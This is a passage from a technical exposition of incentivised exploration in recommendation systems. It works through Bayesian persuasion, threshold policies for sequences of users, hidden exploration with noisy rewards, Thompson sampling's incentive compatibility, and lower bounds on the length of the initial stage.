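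| Users and the platform share the same prior. | The platform has to predict what each message would make a user do, and what a user will conclude from a recommendation. |
| Users maximise expected reward. | This is why an action that is best after each of several messages is still best when the user knows only that one of them applies. |
| Users have no outside information. | The average is over everything the platform might know, so a user who could rule out some of it would calculate a different average. |
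| Each user chooses once. | Only today's reward enters the inequality, so users have no reason to experiment for later or to bargain with the platform. |
| Indifferent users do as the platform suggests. | The inequality allows an expected gain of exactly zero. |

A user may reject a recommendation if they have a different prior or outside information. In the example with equally likely gaps of +0.3 and -0.2, a user who thought the bad case twice as likely as the good one would refuse "choose 2", for the reason given earlier. Chakarov and colleagues say the standard model assumes one-sided information asymmetry, meaning that the platform knows everything the user knows. But a driver who has heard about the back road from a friend may know that today is one of the bad cases.

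*The Recommendation Principle in Information Design* (Murra-Anton, Rubbini and Serrano, 2025) shows that, in the basic case where a user's choice depends only on what they believe after reading the message, recommendations are enough if and only if the set of beliefs that favour each action is convex. This means that if an action is best under two different beliefs, it must also be best under any mixture of them. Users who maximise expected reward meet this condition because expected reward is linear in probabilities.

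Replacing a longer message with a recommendation can fail if the user dislikes uncertainty for its own sake. Let p be the probability that a restaurant serves Thai food and 1 - p the probability that it serves Italian. Suppose that staying at home is worth 0.1 to this user and going to the restaurant is worth 1/4 - p(1 - p), a formula that Murra-Anton and colleagues use for a payoff that depends on how certain someone is. If the platform reveals the cuisine, p is 0 or 1, so going is worth 0.25 and the user goes in either case. If the platform replaces both messages with "go" and the two cuisines are equally likely, going is worth 0 and the user stays at home.

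Murra-Anton and colleagues also show that the argument does not require users to maximise expected reward. It still works for some users who systematically misjudge probabilities and for some who feel losses more than gains, but each departure from the standard assumptions has to pass the paper's test.

The platform must be able to commit to its announced policy, because even a platform that cares only about its users has a reason to depart from it. Suppose it has announced that it will send the second user "choose 2" whenever R1 is below 1, and R1 turns out to be 2. Sending "choose 2" anyway would lower the second user's expected reward by 2 but raise every later user's by 0.45. With a thousand users still to come, a platform that maximises total reward would want to send it. Users who foresaw this would know that "choose 2" can follow high values of R1 as well as low ones, and would stop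 obeying it.

Slivkins lists the power to commit among the assumptions behind the revelation argument, but Murra-Anton and colleagues find that part of the argument holds without it. They show that, under the same convexity condition, any equilibrium of a game with one sender, one receiver and no commitment has a counterpart in which the sender only recommends actions and the receiver follows. Commitment matters more for what the recommendations can achieve. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2010) prove in the web appendix to *Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender who commits to a signal and lets the receiver see its result does at least as well as in any other communication game.

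**One choice per user.** Myerson's 1986 paper is about games with many stages, and it applies here less straightforwardly than the usual citation suggests. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) shows that the principle can fail when people both act and report information over several stages. Françoise Forges proved in 1986 that it holds for Nash equilibrium. But in games with several stages, economists usually want *sequential equilibrium*, which also requires people to behave sensibly after events that were never supposed to happen. Under that stricter standard, a mediator sometimes needs an extra message that is not a recommendation. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, the mediator uses this message to promise to ignore whatever the player reports later.

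Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove that this problem does not arise in the model of Kremer and colleagues. Each user in that model acts once, and the reward depends only on the user's own action and its quality. Changing what one user would do after an unexpected event therefore does not affect anyone else's reasons to obey. Returning users would not fit this description. Bergemann and Morris point out that when people choose repeatedly, a designer can also use information to reward past behaviour.

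Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Slivkins assumes instead that an indifferent user takes action 1, and the revelation argument still works. The recommendation "choose 2" replaces only messages that led the user to take action 2. Under Slivkins's assumption, the user strictly preferred action 2 after each of those messages, and so still strictly prefers it when told only "choose 2".

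The tie rule affects how much exploration the platform can get, though only slightly in the running example. Lowering the cut-off for the second user from 1 to 0.9 gives that user an expected gain of 0.05 instead of leaving them indifferent, and reduces the chance of exploration only from 33% to 32%. Chakarov and colleagues show that for some other priors, requiring a strict gain makes regret linear.

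Bergemann and Morris name some further conditions that researchers on incentivised exploration usually take for granted. The designer must be free to use any messages and must be the only designer. The designer can no longer merge good records with bad ones if a law forces hospitals to publish their results, or if a rival app covers the same roads and shows its users everything.

They also assume that using information takes no effort. Suppose that the effort of opening the app lowers the payoff of the user in the earlier table by 0.03. The merged recommendations are worth only 0.02 to this user, who will not read them, while the full records are worth 0.06. A bare recommendation that named the action that looks best each time would lead to the same choices as the full records, so it would also be worth 0.06. Murra-Anton and colleagues confirm that recommendations are still enough in a model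 by Dall'Ara (2024), in which attention takes effort. But the platform can explore less, because its advice has to be good enough to be worth reading.

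## Persuading one user, then a line of users, when outcomes are certain

When rewards are certain, we can calculate exactly how many bad cases a platform can hide behind a recommendation before users stop following it, first for one user and then for a line of users.

### One user

Suppose action 1 gives a reward of either 0.2 or 1.0, with equal chance. The platform has seen someone take it, so it knows which. Nobody has taken action 2, which is worth 0.5 on average. The platform wants the next user to try action 2. Without any message, that user takes action 1, because it is worth 0.6 on average.

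If the platform reveals action 1's reward, the user takes action 2 when that reward is 0.2 and action 1 when it is 1.0. The user therefore tries action 2 with probability 0.5.

Now suppose the platform only makes a recommendation. It says "choose 2" every time action 1 pays 0.2, and also with some probability x when action 1 pays 1.0. Obeying gains the user 0.3 in the low case and costs 0.5 in the high case. The user obeys as long as

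0.5 × 0.3 ≥ 0.5 × x × 0.5,

which holds for any x up to 0.6. The platform can therefore get action 2 tried after every low value and after 60% of the high ones, with a total probability of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

This is a small case of Bayesian persuasion, the model of Kamenica and Gentzkow. Slivkins mentions a prosecutor who chooses which evidence to seek and a school that chooses how to grade its students. The prosecutor can influence what a judge will know, and the school what an employer will know, but they can't make the decision themselves.

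Slivkins derives a general formula for two possible values. Let action 1 pay either vL or vH, with prior mean m1, and let action 2 have prior mean m2, where vL ≤ m2 ≤ m1 ≤ vH. The highest probability with which the platform can get action 2 tried is

(vH - m1) / (vH - m2).

In the example this is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

The first step of the proof is to find the best beliefs to give the user, and the second is to work out the messages. In the example, a user who reads "choose 2" thinks that action 1 gives a reward of 1.0 with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. A user who reads "choose 1" is certain that it does. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each message is sent, is 0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, which is the prior probability. Beliefs that average to the prior are *Bayes-plausible*. By the law of iterated expectations, every messaging policy produces Bayes-plausible beliefs.

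The converse also holds, and it is what makes the method work. For any Bayes-plausible pair of beliefs, the platform can find a policy that produces them. After a given value, it sends each message with probability

(belief in that value after the message) × (probability of the message) / (prior probability of the value).

For the message "choose 2" after a value of 1.0, this is 0.375 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.6, as before.

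The rest is short. Let q be the probability of "choose 2", and let a and b be the posterior means of action 1 after "choose 2" and "choose 1". Bayes-plausibility requires qa + (1 - q)b = m1, so

q = (b - m1) / (b - a).

This increases with both a and b, so the platform wants both as high as possible. But a can't exceed m2, or the user would refuse action 2, and b can't exceed vH. Setting a = m2 and b = vH gives the formula. The best policy leaves the user indifferent after "choose 2" and fully informed after "choose 1".

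Under full revelation, the probability that the user chooses action 2 is (vH - m1)/(vH - vL), which is the persuasion formula with vL in place of m2. A user who learns that action 1 yields 0.2 will switch, but a mean of 0.5 would have been low enough. A bare recommendation can make the user switch more often because it covers every case where action 1 yields 0.2 and some where it yields vH, which brings the mean up to 0.5. If ties go to action 1, as Slivkins assumes, the platform can get as close to a probability of 0.8 as it likes but not reach it.

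At the limit, the user earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6 on average, no more than with no message. Full revelation would give the user 0.75, so the platform uses the entire value of its information, 0.15, to get the user to explore.

### A line of users

The second user in a line is in the same position as the single user, because the platform has learned only R1 from the first user. In the running example, R1 can take any value between -1 and 5, so the platform needs no coin toss. It recommends action 2 whenever R1 is at most 1, the cut-off found earlier. This raises the chance of exploration from 1/6 under full revelation to 1/3.

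User 3 is easier to persuade, because by then the platform may know both rewards. Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy for the whole line is a *threshold policy*. The platform sets rising thresholds i2, i3, i4 and so on. User t is the first to try action 2 if R1 lies between the previous threshold and i_t. The platform then recommends the better action to everyone after user t.

With m2 for the prior mean of action 2, user t obeys "choose 2" if

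∫ (R2 - R1) dπ, over R1 ≤ i_(t-1) and R2 > R1 ≥ ∫ (R1 - m2) dπ, over i_(t-1) < R1 ≤ i_t,

where π is the joint prior distribution of the two rewards. This extends the earlier comparison for user 3 to any user, with the gain from exploitation on the left and the loss from exploration on the right.

The platform should explore as early as this constraint allows. Suppose it leaves a few exploratory cases to user 5, although user 4 would still obey if given them. If user 4 explores in those cases instead, user 5 gets the better of two known rewards. So every explorer except the last should explore until they are indifferent between obeying and ignoring the recommendation.

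It should also start with low values of R1. Exploring when R1 is below m2 involves no expected loss, since a user who knew R1 was that low would want action 2 anyway. Above m2, suppose a policy has user 3 explore at some high values and leaves some lower ones to user 5. Kremer and colleagues swap some of user 3's high values for some of the lower ones, keeping user 3's expected loss the same. User 3 can then explore in more cases, because the expected loss from exploring is smaller when R1 is low. Action 2 is also more likely to prove better when R1 is low.

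The difference is large in the running example. When R1 is 1, a user who explores loses 1 on average, so an expected loss of 0.1 allows exploring in 10% of cases. When R1 is 4, it allows only 2.5%. Knowing R2 gains each later user 0.8 on average when R1 is 1, but only 0.05 when R1 is 4. The same expected loss therefore brings a later user 0.08 if the platform explores when R1 is near 1, which is 64 times the 0.00125 it brings near 4. Those gains also persuade the next user to explore.

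### The thresholds in the running example

For a given value r of R1, knowing both rewards is worth (5 - r)²/20. Putting this into the constraint and making it an equality gives each threshold from the one before:

i_t² = i_(t-1)² + [216 - (5 - i_(t-1))³] / 30.

Starting from i2 = 1, the policy is as follows.

| User | Tries action 2 first if R1 is | Chance | Gain from exploitation | Loss from exploration |
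|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 1 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 15% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 4.45 to 5 | 9% | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 7 onwards | never | 0% | 0.60 | 0 |

User 2's loss is zero because the cases where R1 is below 0 cancel those where it is above 0. Kremer and colleagues give user 3's threshold as 3.23 and say exploration ends with user 4, because their appendix omits the one-in-two probability that action 2 proved better and contains a small arithmetic error.

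User 3 has good reason to be suspicious of "choose 2", because 59% of the time user 3 reads it, nobody has tried action 2 yet. User 3 loses an average of 1.73 in those cases and gains an average of 2.53 in the others. Weighted by how often they occur, the losses and gains balance exactly.

### How many users have to explore

The losses in the table add up to 2, the difference between the two prior means. If someone is to try action 2 whatever R1 is, one user somewhere in the line must take an action worth 0 on average instead of one worth 2. The threshold policy splits this loss among users in amounts they will accept.

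Kremer and colleagues use this to limit the number of explorers. User 3 accepts an instalment of a = 0.42, and the instalments grow from there because the platform knows more and more, except that the last one may be smaller. A total of m1 - m2 can contain only so many instalments of at least a. Their proof shows that exploration ends no later than user 3 + (m1 - m2)/a, which is 7.7 here, so user 7 at the latest. (The theorem as printed leaves out the 3. It would put the end before user 5, which is too early.)

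The limit doesn't depend on how many users arrive. The total loss compared with always taking the better action therefore stays bounded, and the average loss per user shrinks in proportion to 1/T. In the running example, the total loss is 3.43. A platform that could give orders would lose 3.20, so having to persuade users adds only 0.23 to the total, however many users arrive.

The limit is large when action 1 is very unlikely to disappoint, because a is then small, but exploration can still finish quickly. If R1 could go no lower than -0.1 instead of -1, user 2 would explore only up to 0.1, and the limit would be above 50. Calculating the thresholds shows that exploration would end with user 10. Each discovery makes the next recommendation more credible, which helps make up for a slow start.

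With a limited number of users, some exploration isn't worthwhile even if users would agree to it. If T users arrive in total, user t should explore only up to the value v at which the expected benefit to everyone still to come equals the cost:

(T - t) × E[max(R2 - v, 0)] = v - m2.

This cut-off falls as the line gets shorter, although Kremer and colleagues write that it rises. With 100 users in the running example, user 5 would explore up to 4.07 instead of 4.45, and nobody would explore after that. With ten users, exploration would end with user 3, at 2.39. This is almost entirely because the line is short, since even a platform that could give orders would stop at 4.09 with 100 users and at 2.50 with ten.

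### More than two actions

A third action makes the problem much harder, because the platform must also decide which untried action to explore next. Cohen and Mansour (2019), in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration*, solve it for any number of actions, but only when rewards are deterministic and limited to particular values. The action that looks best at the start has a reward of -1, 0 or 1 (or, in an extension, any value from -1 to 1), and every other action has a reward of either -1 or 1.

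If action 1 yields 1, no other action can do better. If it yields -1, every user is willing to try another action. The difficult case is 0, because the other actions yield less than 0 on average. In that case, the platform mixes in exploration as before, and finishes exploring the more promising actions before starting on the less promising ones.

In Cohen and Mansour's policy, the platform draws one random number at the start, which determines which user will explore each action if that is still necessary. The rule guarantees that these are different users in the right order. If the platform tossed a separate coin for each user and action, it might select the same user to explore two actions, which would delay one of them, or select action 3 for exploration before action 2. With enough users, the policy both ends exploration as early as possible and maximises total reward.

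### Who pays for the exploration

The threshold policy makes earlier users worse off to benefit later ones. The table compares average rewards in the running example. The last column shows what a single user would earn by reading the platform's records while everyone else got only recommendations.

| User | Full revelation | Threshold policy | Threshold policy, with private access to the records |
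|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.42 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| 7 onwards | 2.25 | 2.60 | 2.60 |

The platform collects information through users 2 to 5, but they earn 2.00 on average, the same as if it told them nothing. User 6 earns slightly more, because there is not enough exploration left to use up the whole gain from that information. From user 7 on, everyone gets the better action.

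Under the threshold policy, users 2 to 6 together lose about 0.93 compared with full revelation, and each later user gains 0.35, so total reward is higher from user 9 onward. The early loss is very small for a navigation app with thousands of drivers, but a hospital that will treat eight patients with a rare disease would do better with full revelation than with this version of the policy.

These are averages taken before anyone knows R1, and individual explorers can do far worse. User 6 explores in only 9% of cases, but gives up about 4.7 on average in those cases because R1 is then near its maximum.

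If the platform had money to spend, Kremer and colleagues would give it all to user 2, because an early discovery helps everyone who comes later. In the running example, a payment of 2 would persuade user 2 to try action 2 whatever the value of R1. Total reward would rise by only 0.23, but users 3 to 6 would no longer have to explore.

Every number in the last column of the table is at least as high as the one beside it. This follows from a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in 1951. By the theorem, one source of information, A, is at least as useful as another, B, to every decision-maker, whatever their aims and options, exactly when someone who had A could produce B from it by dropping details or adding random noise. Economists call B a *garbling* of A. A bare recommendation is a garbling of the history, since the platform computes it from the history and perhaps a coin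 toss. So no user can do better with the recommendation than with the history. Users 2 to 6 would do strictly better with the history, while later users would make the same choice either way.

The theorem compares two ways of reporting the same records, so it does not show that full revelation is the better policy. Under full revelation, user 7 would usually see only R1 in the history, and a recommendation based on both rewards is not a garbling of that history.

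### Users who do not know their place in line

All these thresholds assume that users know exactly how many people came before them. User 3 knows that exploration has barely begun, and will follow the recommendation only if he expects not to lose by it. A user who might be anywhere in the line is easier to persuade, because he is unlikely to be an explorer and likely to benefit from earlier exploration.

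Kremer and colleagues divide the line into blocks, such as drivers before, during and after the rush hour. Users know their block but consider every place in it equally likely. The constraint then applies to the average over the block instead of to each user separately. In the best policy, only the first user in a block ever explores, which lets everyone else in the block benefit from the result.

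In the running example, suppose users 2 to 6 know only that they are among these five. The platform can then have user 2 try action 2 whatever R1 is. User 2 loses 2 on average, and the other four gain 0.60 each, or 2.40 in total, so a user who doesn't know which of the five they are expects to gain 0.08 by obeying. The platform finishes exploring with user 2 instead of user 6, and its total loss is 3.20, the same as if it could give orders.

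If the block is the entire line, each user's interest is the same as the average user's, which the platform is trying to maximise. Kremer and colleagues also prove that merging neighbouring blocks always helps. But they point out that users then have a reason to find out their position in the line, and a driver who discovered that they were user 2 would refuse the recommendation. If users are likely to spend effort on finding out, the platform may do better with the policy for users who know their position.

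Ramalingam and colleagues extend the idea to rewards that are noisy and change slowly over time. They use *swap regret*, the reward lost compared with replacing every recommendation of one action with another, such as taking action 1 whenever the platform recommended action 2. If swap regret is zero, action 2 did at least as well on average as action 1 would have in the rounds where the platform recommended action 2. A user who thinks they are equally likely to be in any round averages over those same rounds, so they do best by following the recommendation.

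Real algorithms only bring swap regret close to zero, so Ramalingam and colleagues prove the slightly weaker result that no user can expect to gain more than a small amount by disobeying when everyone else obeys. The platform needs very little information about users. They may disagree about the rewards, and it doesn't have to know their beliefs. Each user must think every action has a reasonable chance of being the best by some margin. Users must also be a little unsure of their place in line. In the paper's example, customer number 113,495 needs to be uncertain by about 500 places in either direction.

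### When evidence arrives slowly

In the model of Kremer and colleagues, one try reveals everything about an action. Che and Hörner study the opposite case, in which thousands of people may watch a good film before the platform gets proof that it is good. They call it spam when the platform recommends a film without this proof.

A good film is worth 1 to a viewer and a bad one 0, and watching costs c. Users initially think the film is good with probability p0, which is less than c, so they won't watch without a recommendation. The platform also learns a little from its own research. If the film is good, proof arrives sooner or later, so the longer the platform goes without any, the lower its own belief p becomes. Let g be the probability that proof has arrived by now. If the platform recommends a proven film to everyone and an unproven one to a random share α of users, they obey as long as

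g × (1 - c) ≥ (1 - g) × α × (c - p).

This is again a gain from exploitation against a loss from exploration. Since the platform's beliefs must average to p0, g equals (p0 - p)/(1 - p), and the largest share the platform can spam is

α = (1 - c)(p0 - p) / [(1 - p0)(c - p)].

When the film comes out, p equals p0 and the share is zero, because no proof could have arrived yet and a recommendation tells users nothing. As time passes without proof, the platform becomes more pessimistic about the film, but users don't know that. To them, a recommendation is increasingly likely to rest on proof, so the platform can spam more of them.

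Che and Hörner plot a case in which p0 is 1/2 and c is 2/3. The platform can spam 25% of users once its belief has fallen to 0.40, and 31% at 0.35, when the film is no longer worth exploring and spam stops. A platform that could give orders would make everyone watch from the first day and stop at the same belief, reaching it in about a third of the time.

In both models, a platform has to begin with little exploration and can increase it as its recommendations become more credible. In the running example this delay lasts a few users, so the loss per user shrinks towards zero as the line gets longer. In Che and Hörner's model the delay takes real time, during which many people miss a film they would have enjoyed, and the loss does not disappear.

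Both models need something to start the process. In the running example, it is the chance that R1 falls below 0, which gives user 2 a selfish reason to try action 2. In the film example, it is the platform's own research, without which g would stay at zero and users would never follow a recommendation. Che and Hörner cite Pandora, a music service that hires musicologists to classify songs by about 450 attributes. In a numerical example, they find that the platform should do most of its research early, when its recommendations have little credibility.

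Users who trust every recommendation can play the same role. If some users are like this but the platform can't tell which, the best policy starts by recommending the film to everyone. Sceptical users ignore the recommendation, but trusting users watch, and what the platform learns from them eventually makes its recommendations credible to the sceptics too.

The platform can also explore as fast as if it could order users what to watch, provided that users are unsure how long ago the film came out and it is likely to remain of interest for long enough. Most users then expect to have arrived after exploration ended, when every recommendation is based on known results.

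All of this requires the platform to recommend the film to some users without others noticing. On a public site, everyone can see the ratings. If the site planned to start spamming on a particular day, users who knew the policy would recognise the new rating as spam, since proof would be very unlikely to arrive at that exact moment. Che and Hörner show that the site can still explore by starting at a random time, so that a new recommendation might reflect either proof or spam. But exploration is slower on average than with private recommendations, and users are worse off overall.

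## Mixing exploration into recommendations when outcomes are noisy

When travel times vary from day to day, the platform learns little from one journey down the back road. It needs many journeys on each road, and because it never learns either average exactly, it can't use the thresholds that solve the problem when rewards are certain. Mansour and colleagues therefore looked for a simple policy that works with almost any kind of noise, rather than the best possible one. Their platform occasionally recommends whatever a learning algorithm selects and otherwise recommends the action with the highest posterior mean, without telling users which it is doing.

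### Why users obey

Slivkins calls the one-user version *hidden persuasion*. The platform holds some evidence, called the signal. With probability ε it explores by recommending the action picked by a *target rule*, which can be any rule that uses only the signal and perhaps some extra randomness. Otherwise it exploits.

Users don't see the coin toss, so good advice can make up for bad, as it did when the platform sent the same message for good and bad records.

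Let G be the posterior gap, the expected advantage of action 2 given the signal. G⁺ equals G when G is positive, G⁻ equals the size of G when G is negative, and each is zero otherwise. As shown earlier, we only need to check that users will follow "choose 2".

1. The recommendation depends only on the signal and on coin tosses that carry no information about rewards. By the law of iterated expectations, the user's expected gain from obeying "choose 2" is therefore the average of G over the cases that lead to this message.
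2. When the platform exploits, it recommends action 2 exactly when G is positive. These cases contribute (1 - ε) × E[G⁺].
3. When it explores, the worst possible target rule picks action 2 only when G is negative. These cases contribute at least -ε × E[G⁻].

Users therefore obey, whatever the target rule, as long as (1 - ε) × E[G⁺] > ε × E[G⁻], or

ε < E[G⁺] / (E[G⁺] + E[G⁻]).

Slivkins simplifies this to the condition that ε must be below one third of E[G⁺]. He gets the factor of one third by splitting the denominator into two terms and bounding them separately by 2 and 1. But the denominator is the average size of the gap, which can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so any ε below E[G⁺] is safe.

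In the two-value example, the gap is +0.3 or -0.5 with equal chance, so E[G⁺] is 0.15 and E[G⁻] is 0.25.

| Condition | ε must be below |
|---|---|
| One third of E[G⁺] | 0.05 |
| E[G⁺] | 0.15 |
| Exact condition for an arbitrary target rule | 0.375 |
| Exact condition if the target is always action 2 | 0.6 |

The last limit is higher because a target rule that always picks action 2 is sometimes right. When the gap is positive, exploring and exploiting lead to the same recommendation, so the condition becomes E[G⁺] > ε × E[G⁻]. At the limit, the policy is the best possible one found earlier, under which action 2 is tried with probability 0.8.

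A coin toss does much worse than the threshold policy in the running example. There E[G⁺] is 1/12 and E[G⁻] is 25/12, so ε can't exceed 4% even with action 2 as the fixed target. Setting ε to 4% raises the chance that the second user tries action 2 from 17% to 20%. The threshold policy reaches 33% because it explores only when R1 is low, while the coin is just as likely to land on "explore" when R1 is 4 as when it is 1.

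### Collecting evidence before exploring

With noisy rewards, the platform may need several results from action 1 before it can explore. Take the two restaurants from earlier, with one good meal reviewed at the first and prior means of 2/3 and 1/2. One more meal there can't lower the first restaurant's posterior mean below 1/2, so the gap can't become positive. Two bad meals in a row would lower that mean to 2/5.

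| Further meals at the first restaurant | E[G⁺] | Limit on ε, any target rule | Limit on ε, target always the second restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 8% | 9% |
| 10 | 0.032 | 14% | 16% |
| Unlimited | 0.042 | 17% | 20% |

Waiting longer allows a higher rate of exploration per diner, but delays the first visit to the second restaurant. Waiting for ten meals already allows about four fifths of the highest possible rate.

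### Repeating the trick for every user

To serve a sequence of users, the platform first recommends action 1 to a fixed number of them, N0. For each later user, it tosses the coin again. When it explores, it recommends the next action chosen by an ordinary bandit algorithm and passes the reward back to the algorithm. When it exploits, it bases its recommendation on all the evidence from the exploratory rounds, including the first N0.

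The platform never has to lower ε. E[G⁺] is the average amount by which a user who could see the evidence would do better than one who always took action 1. More evidence can't reduce this amount, since the user who sees it could ignore the extra results. So if ε is low enough for user N0 + 1, it is low enough for every later user.

Mansour and colleagues originally used groups of users instead of independent coin tosses. The platform divides the line into groups of L and picks one member of each at random to explore. With action 2 as the target, users obey if L is at least

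1 + (m1 - m2) / E[G⁺],

and large enough for the initial evidence. In the two-value example the formula gives 1.67, so groups of two are enough. The number of explorers is then certain, and the platform knows in advance when it will have, say, fifty results for action 2.

With more than two actions, a user who is told to choose action 3 must not want to switch to action 1 or action 2. Mansour and colleagues solve this by comparing the actions in sequence. The platform gathers results for action 1, then hides trials of action 2 among recommendations of action 1 or whichever action currently looks best. It then hides trials of action 3 among recommendations of the winner of that comparison, and repeats the process for each remaining action.

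Because the bandit algorithm is a separate component, the platform can replace it without redesigning the incentives. The new algorithm could take account of users' known characteristics, learn from additional feedback such as ratings of each course in a meal, or find the worst actions so that a regulator can ban them. Users would have no reason of their own to study bad options in detail, but they will still follow this last algorithm's recommendations.

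### Regret and the price of incentives

The exploitation rounds are at least as good on average as the exploration rounds, because they use the same evidence to pick the best-looking action. Slivkins uses this to show that

Bayesian regret ≤ N0 + (1/ε) × (expected regret of the bandit algorithm over its own rounds).

The bandit algorithm gets only about εT of the T users. If its regret over n rounds grows like √n, the second term grows like √(T/ε). A platform that could give users orders would have the same growth in T, but without the factor of 1/√ε. In the two-value example, this factor is about 1.6 at ε = 0.375 and about 4.5 at ε = 0.05, so the loose condition, though safe, would nearly triple the bound on regret.

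The *price of incentives* is the performance a platform loses because users must want to follow its recommendations. Here it consists of N0 and the factor that depends on ε. Neither grows with the number of users, but both depend on the prior and can be arbitrarily large. If users are almost certain that action 1 is better, E[G⁺] is tiny and the platform can rarely explore.

So far the platform has needed the exact prior to calculate posterior means. Mansour and colleagues also give a version that compares average rewards instead. For this version, the platform needs to know the order of the prior means, the lowest prior mean to within a factor of two, and a number N of initial results that is large enough for the prior. Choosing N too high is safe but lengthens the initial stage, which can take about N² users with two actions. After that stage, regret grows at nearly the best possible rate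 for every pair of true rewards, not just on average over the prior. Users can have different priors if they rank the actions in the same order and each user's beliefs meet the same conditions. The method requires that actions are independent under the prior and that every average reward between 0 and 1 is possible.

### Actions that no message can get users to try

Hidden exploration works only if results from action 1 can make action 2 look better. Let G(n) be the posterior gap after n results from action 1. The condition is

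Pr( G(n) > 0 ) > 0 for some finite n.

The condition is sufficient because E[G⁺] is then positive, which leaves room for some exploration. It is also necessary if users need a strict gain to choose action 2. If the condition fails, the first user takes action 1. As long as nobody has taken action 2, the platform knows only results from action 1, and the gap is zero or negative after any such results. Any recommendation of action 2 would average over these gaps, so the next user would refuse it, and by the same argument so would every user after that.

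If the two rewards are independent under the prior, the condition is that action 1's true average has some chance of being below action 2's prior mean. If the rewards are correlated, it can be impossible to persuade anyone to try action 2 even when it has a good chance of being better. Suppose the main road saves X minutes on average and the back road saves X - D, where D has a mean of 3 but may well be negative. If D is independent of X, a million journeys on the main road reveal X almost perfectly but provide no information about D. Drivers would still expect the back road to save three minutes less, whatever the records contain, so no message can get anyone to take it. The platform would have to get its first results in some other way, such as by paying a driver.

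Sellke and Slivkins extend the condition to any number of independent actions. A platform can get users to try action i if and only if every other action has some chance of being worth less than action i's prior mean. The exception is a degenerate case in which an action's average reward is always either 1 or one other fixed value. The platform can explore all the actions that meet the condition within a time it can fix in advance.

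### Thompson sampling

The policies so far were designed around users' incentives. Sellke and Slivkins found that *Thompson sampling*, an ordinary bandit algorithm proposed by William Thompson in 1933, satisfies those incentives without changes once it has enough data. It recommends each action with the posterior probability that the action is best. If the records imply a 70% chance that the main road is faster, the platform sends 70% of drivers there. To do this, the platform draws one possible set of average rewards from its posterior distribution and recommends the action that is best in that draw.

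Without initial data, users may refuse Thompson sampling's advice. In the running example, if R1 is r, action 2 is better with probability (5 - r)/10, so Thompson sampling recommends it to the second user with that probability. Averaged over R1, this is 30% of the time, slightly less than under the threshold policy. But when Thompson sampling recommends action 2, R1 averages 1 and action 2 averages 0, so a user would lose 1 on average by obeying. Like the coin toss, Thompson sampling explores too often when R1 is high.

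More data solves this problem. Consider a recommendation of action i, and a user who wonders whether action j would be better. The law of iterated expectations implies that the user will obey if

E[ (estimated advantage of i over j) × 1(i is truly best) ] ≥ 0,

where the estimates are posterior means. With perfect estimates this would be obvious, because an action that is truly best can't have a negative advantage. Real estimates contain errors, but with n results for each action these are only about 1/√n in size. Sellke and Slivkins show that the errors are too small to matter once the platform has

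N = C × log(1/δ) / η²

results for every action. Here C is a constant, δ is the lowest prior probability that any given action is best, and η is the lowest value of E[max(μi - μj, 0)] over all pairs of actions. The proof assumes that actions are independent under the prior.

If all prior means are equal, Thompson sampling is BIC from the first user. Suppose diners consider every success rate equally likely for each of two restaurants. The first diner is indifferent between them. After one good meal at restaurant A, its posterior mean is 2/3, while B's is still 1/2. Thompson sampling then recommends A with probability 2/3, the probability that A is better. After a bad meal, A's posterior mean and the probability of recommending it are both 1/3. Averaged over these cases and the matching ones for B, the second diner's chance of a good meal is 1/18 higher at the recommended restaurant than at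 the other. Sellke and Slivkins prove that once Thompson sampling is BIC for one user, it remains so for every later user.

Incentivising exploration now adds only the loss incurred while collecting the first N results per action, because the platform then runs one of the best known bandit algorithms without slowing it down. If all priors are beta distributions (the family that describes beliefs about a success rate after some good and bad results) and none is too firm, N grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that restaurants could pay an entry fee to finance their own initial results, and this fee would rise just as slowly with the number of restaurants.

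The platform must fix the time of the switch to Thompson sampling in advance. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, the timing could reveal information. For example, suppose the initial policy spends a long time on action 2 when that action is good and stops early when it is bad. A user who received "choose 2" from Thompson sampling unusually early could then infer that action 2 is bad.

### How many users the initial stage takes

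A short argument by Sellke and Slivkins, slightly sharpened here for two actions, gives a minimum. Suppose a BIC policy guarantees that at least one of the first T users tries action 2. Each user who takes action 2 must expect to gain from it or at least not to lose. Adding this up over all users gives

E[ (number of users who take action 2) × (μ2 - μ1) ] ≥ 0.

When action 2 is worse, at least one user takes it. When it is better, at most T - 1 do, because the first user always takes action 1. Therefore

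T - 1 ≥ E[max(μ1 - μ2, 0)] / E[max(μ2 - μ1, 0)].

In the running example, the right side is 2.6/0.6 = 4.33, so at least six users are needed. The threshold policy finishes exploring with user 6, so no policy can be faster.

The minimum grows very quickly as beliefs become firmer. Suppose diners start out thinking every success rate is equally likely at each of two restaurants. After updating on some number of earlier meals at each, they expect a success rate of 2/3 at one and 1/3 at the other.

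| Earlier meals at each restaurant | Fewest diners needed to guarantee a visit to the second |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 27 |
| 10 | 96 |
| 22 | 799 |

Mansour and colleagues conjectured that a loss that depends on the prior is unavoidable. Sellke and Slivkins confirm this and show that the number of users required grows exponentially with the strength of their beliefs. With two actions, though, it grows exponentially only with the strength of the weaker belief. A navigation app can therefore explore an unfamiliar back road with a moderate number of drivers, even if they know the main road extremely well. Exploration is difficult when drivers have firm opinions about both roads.

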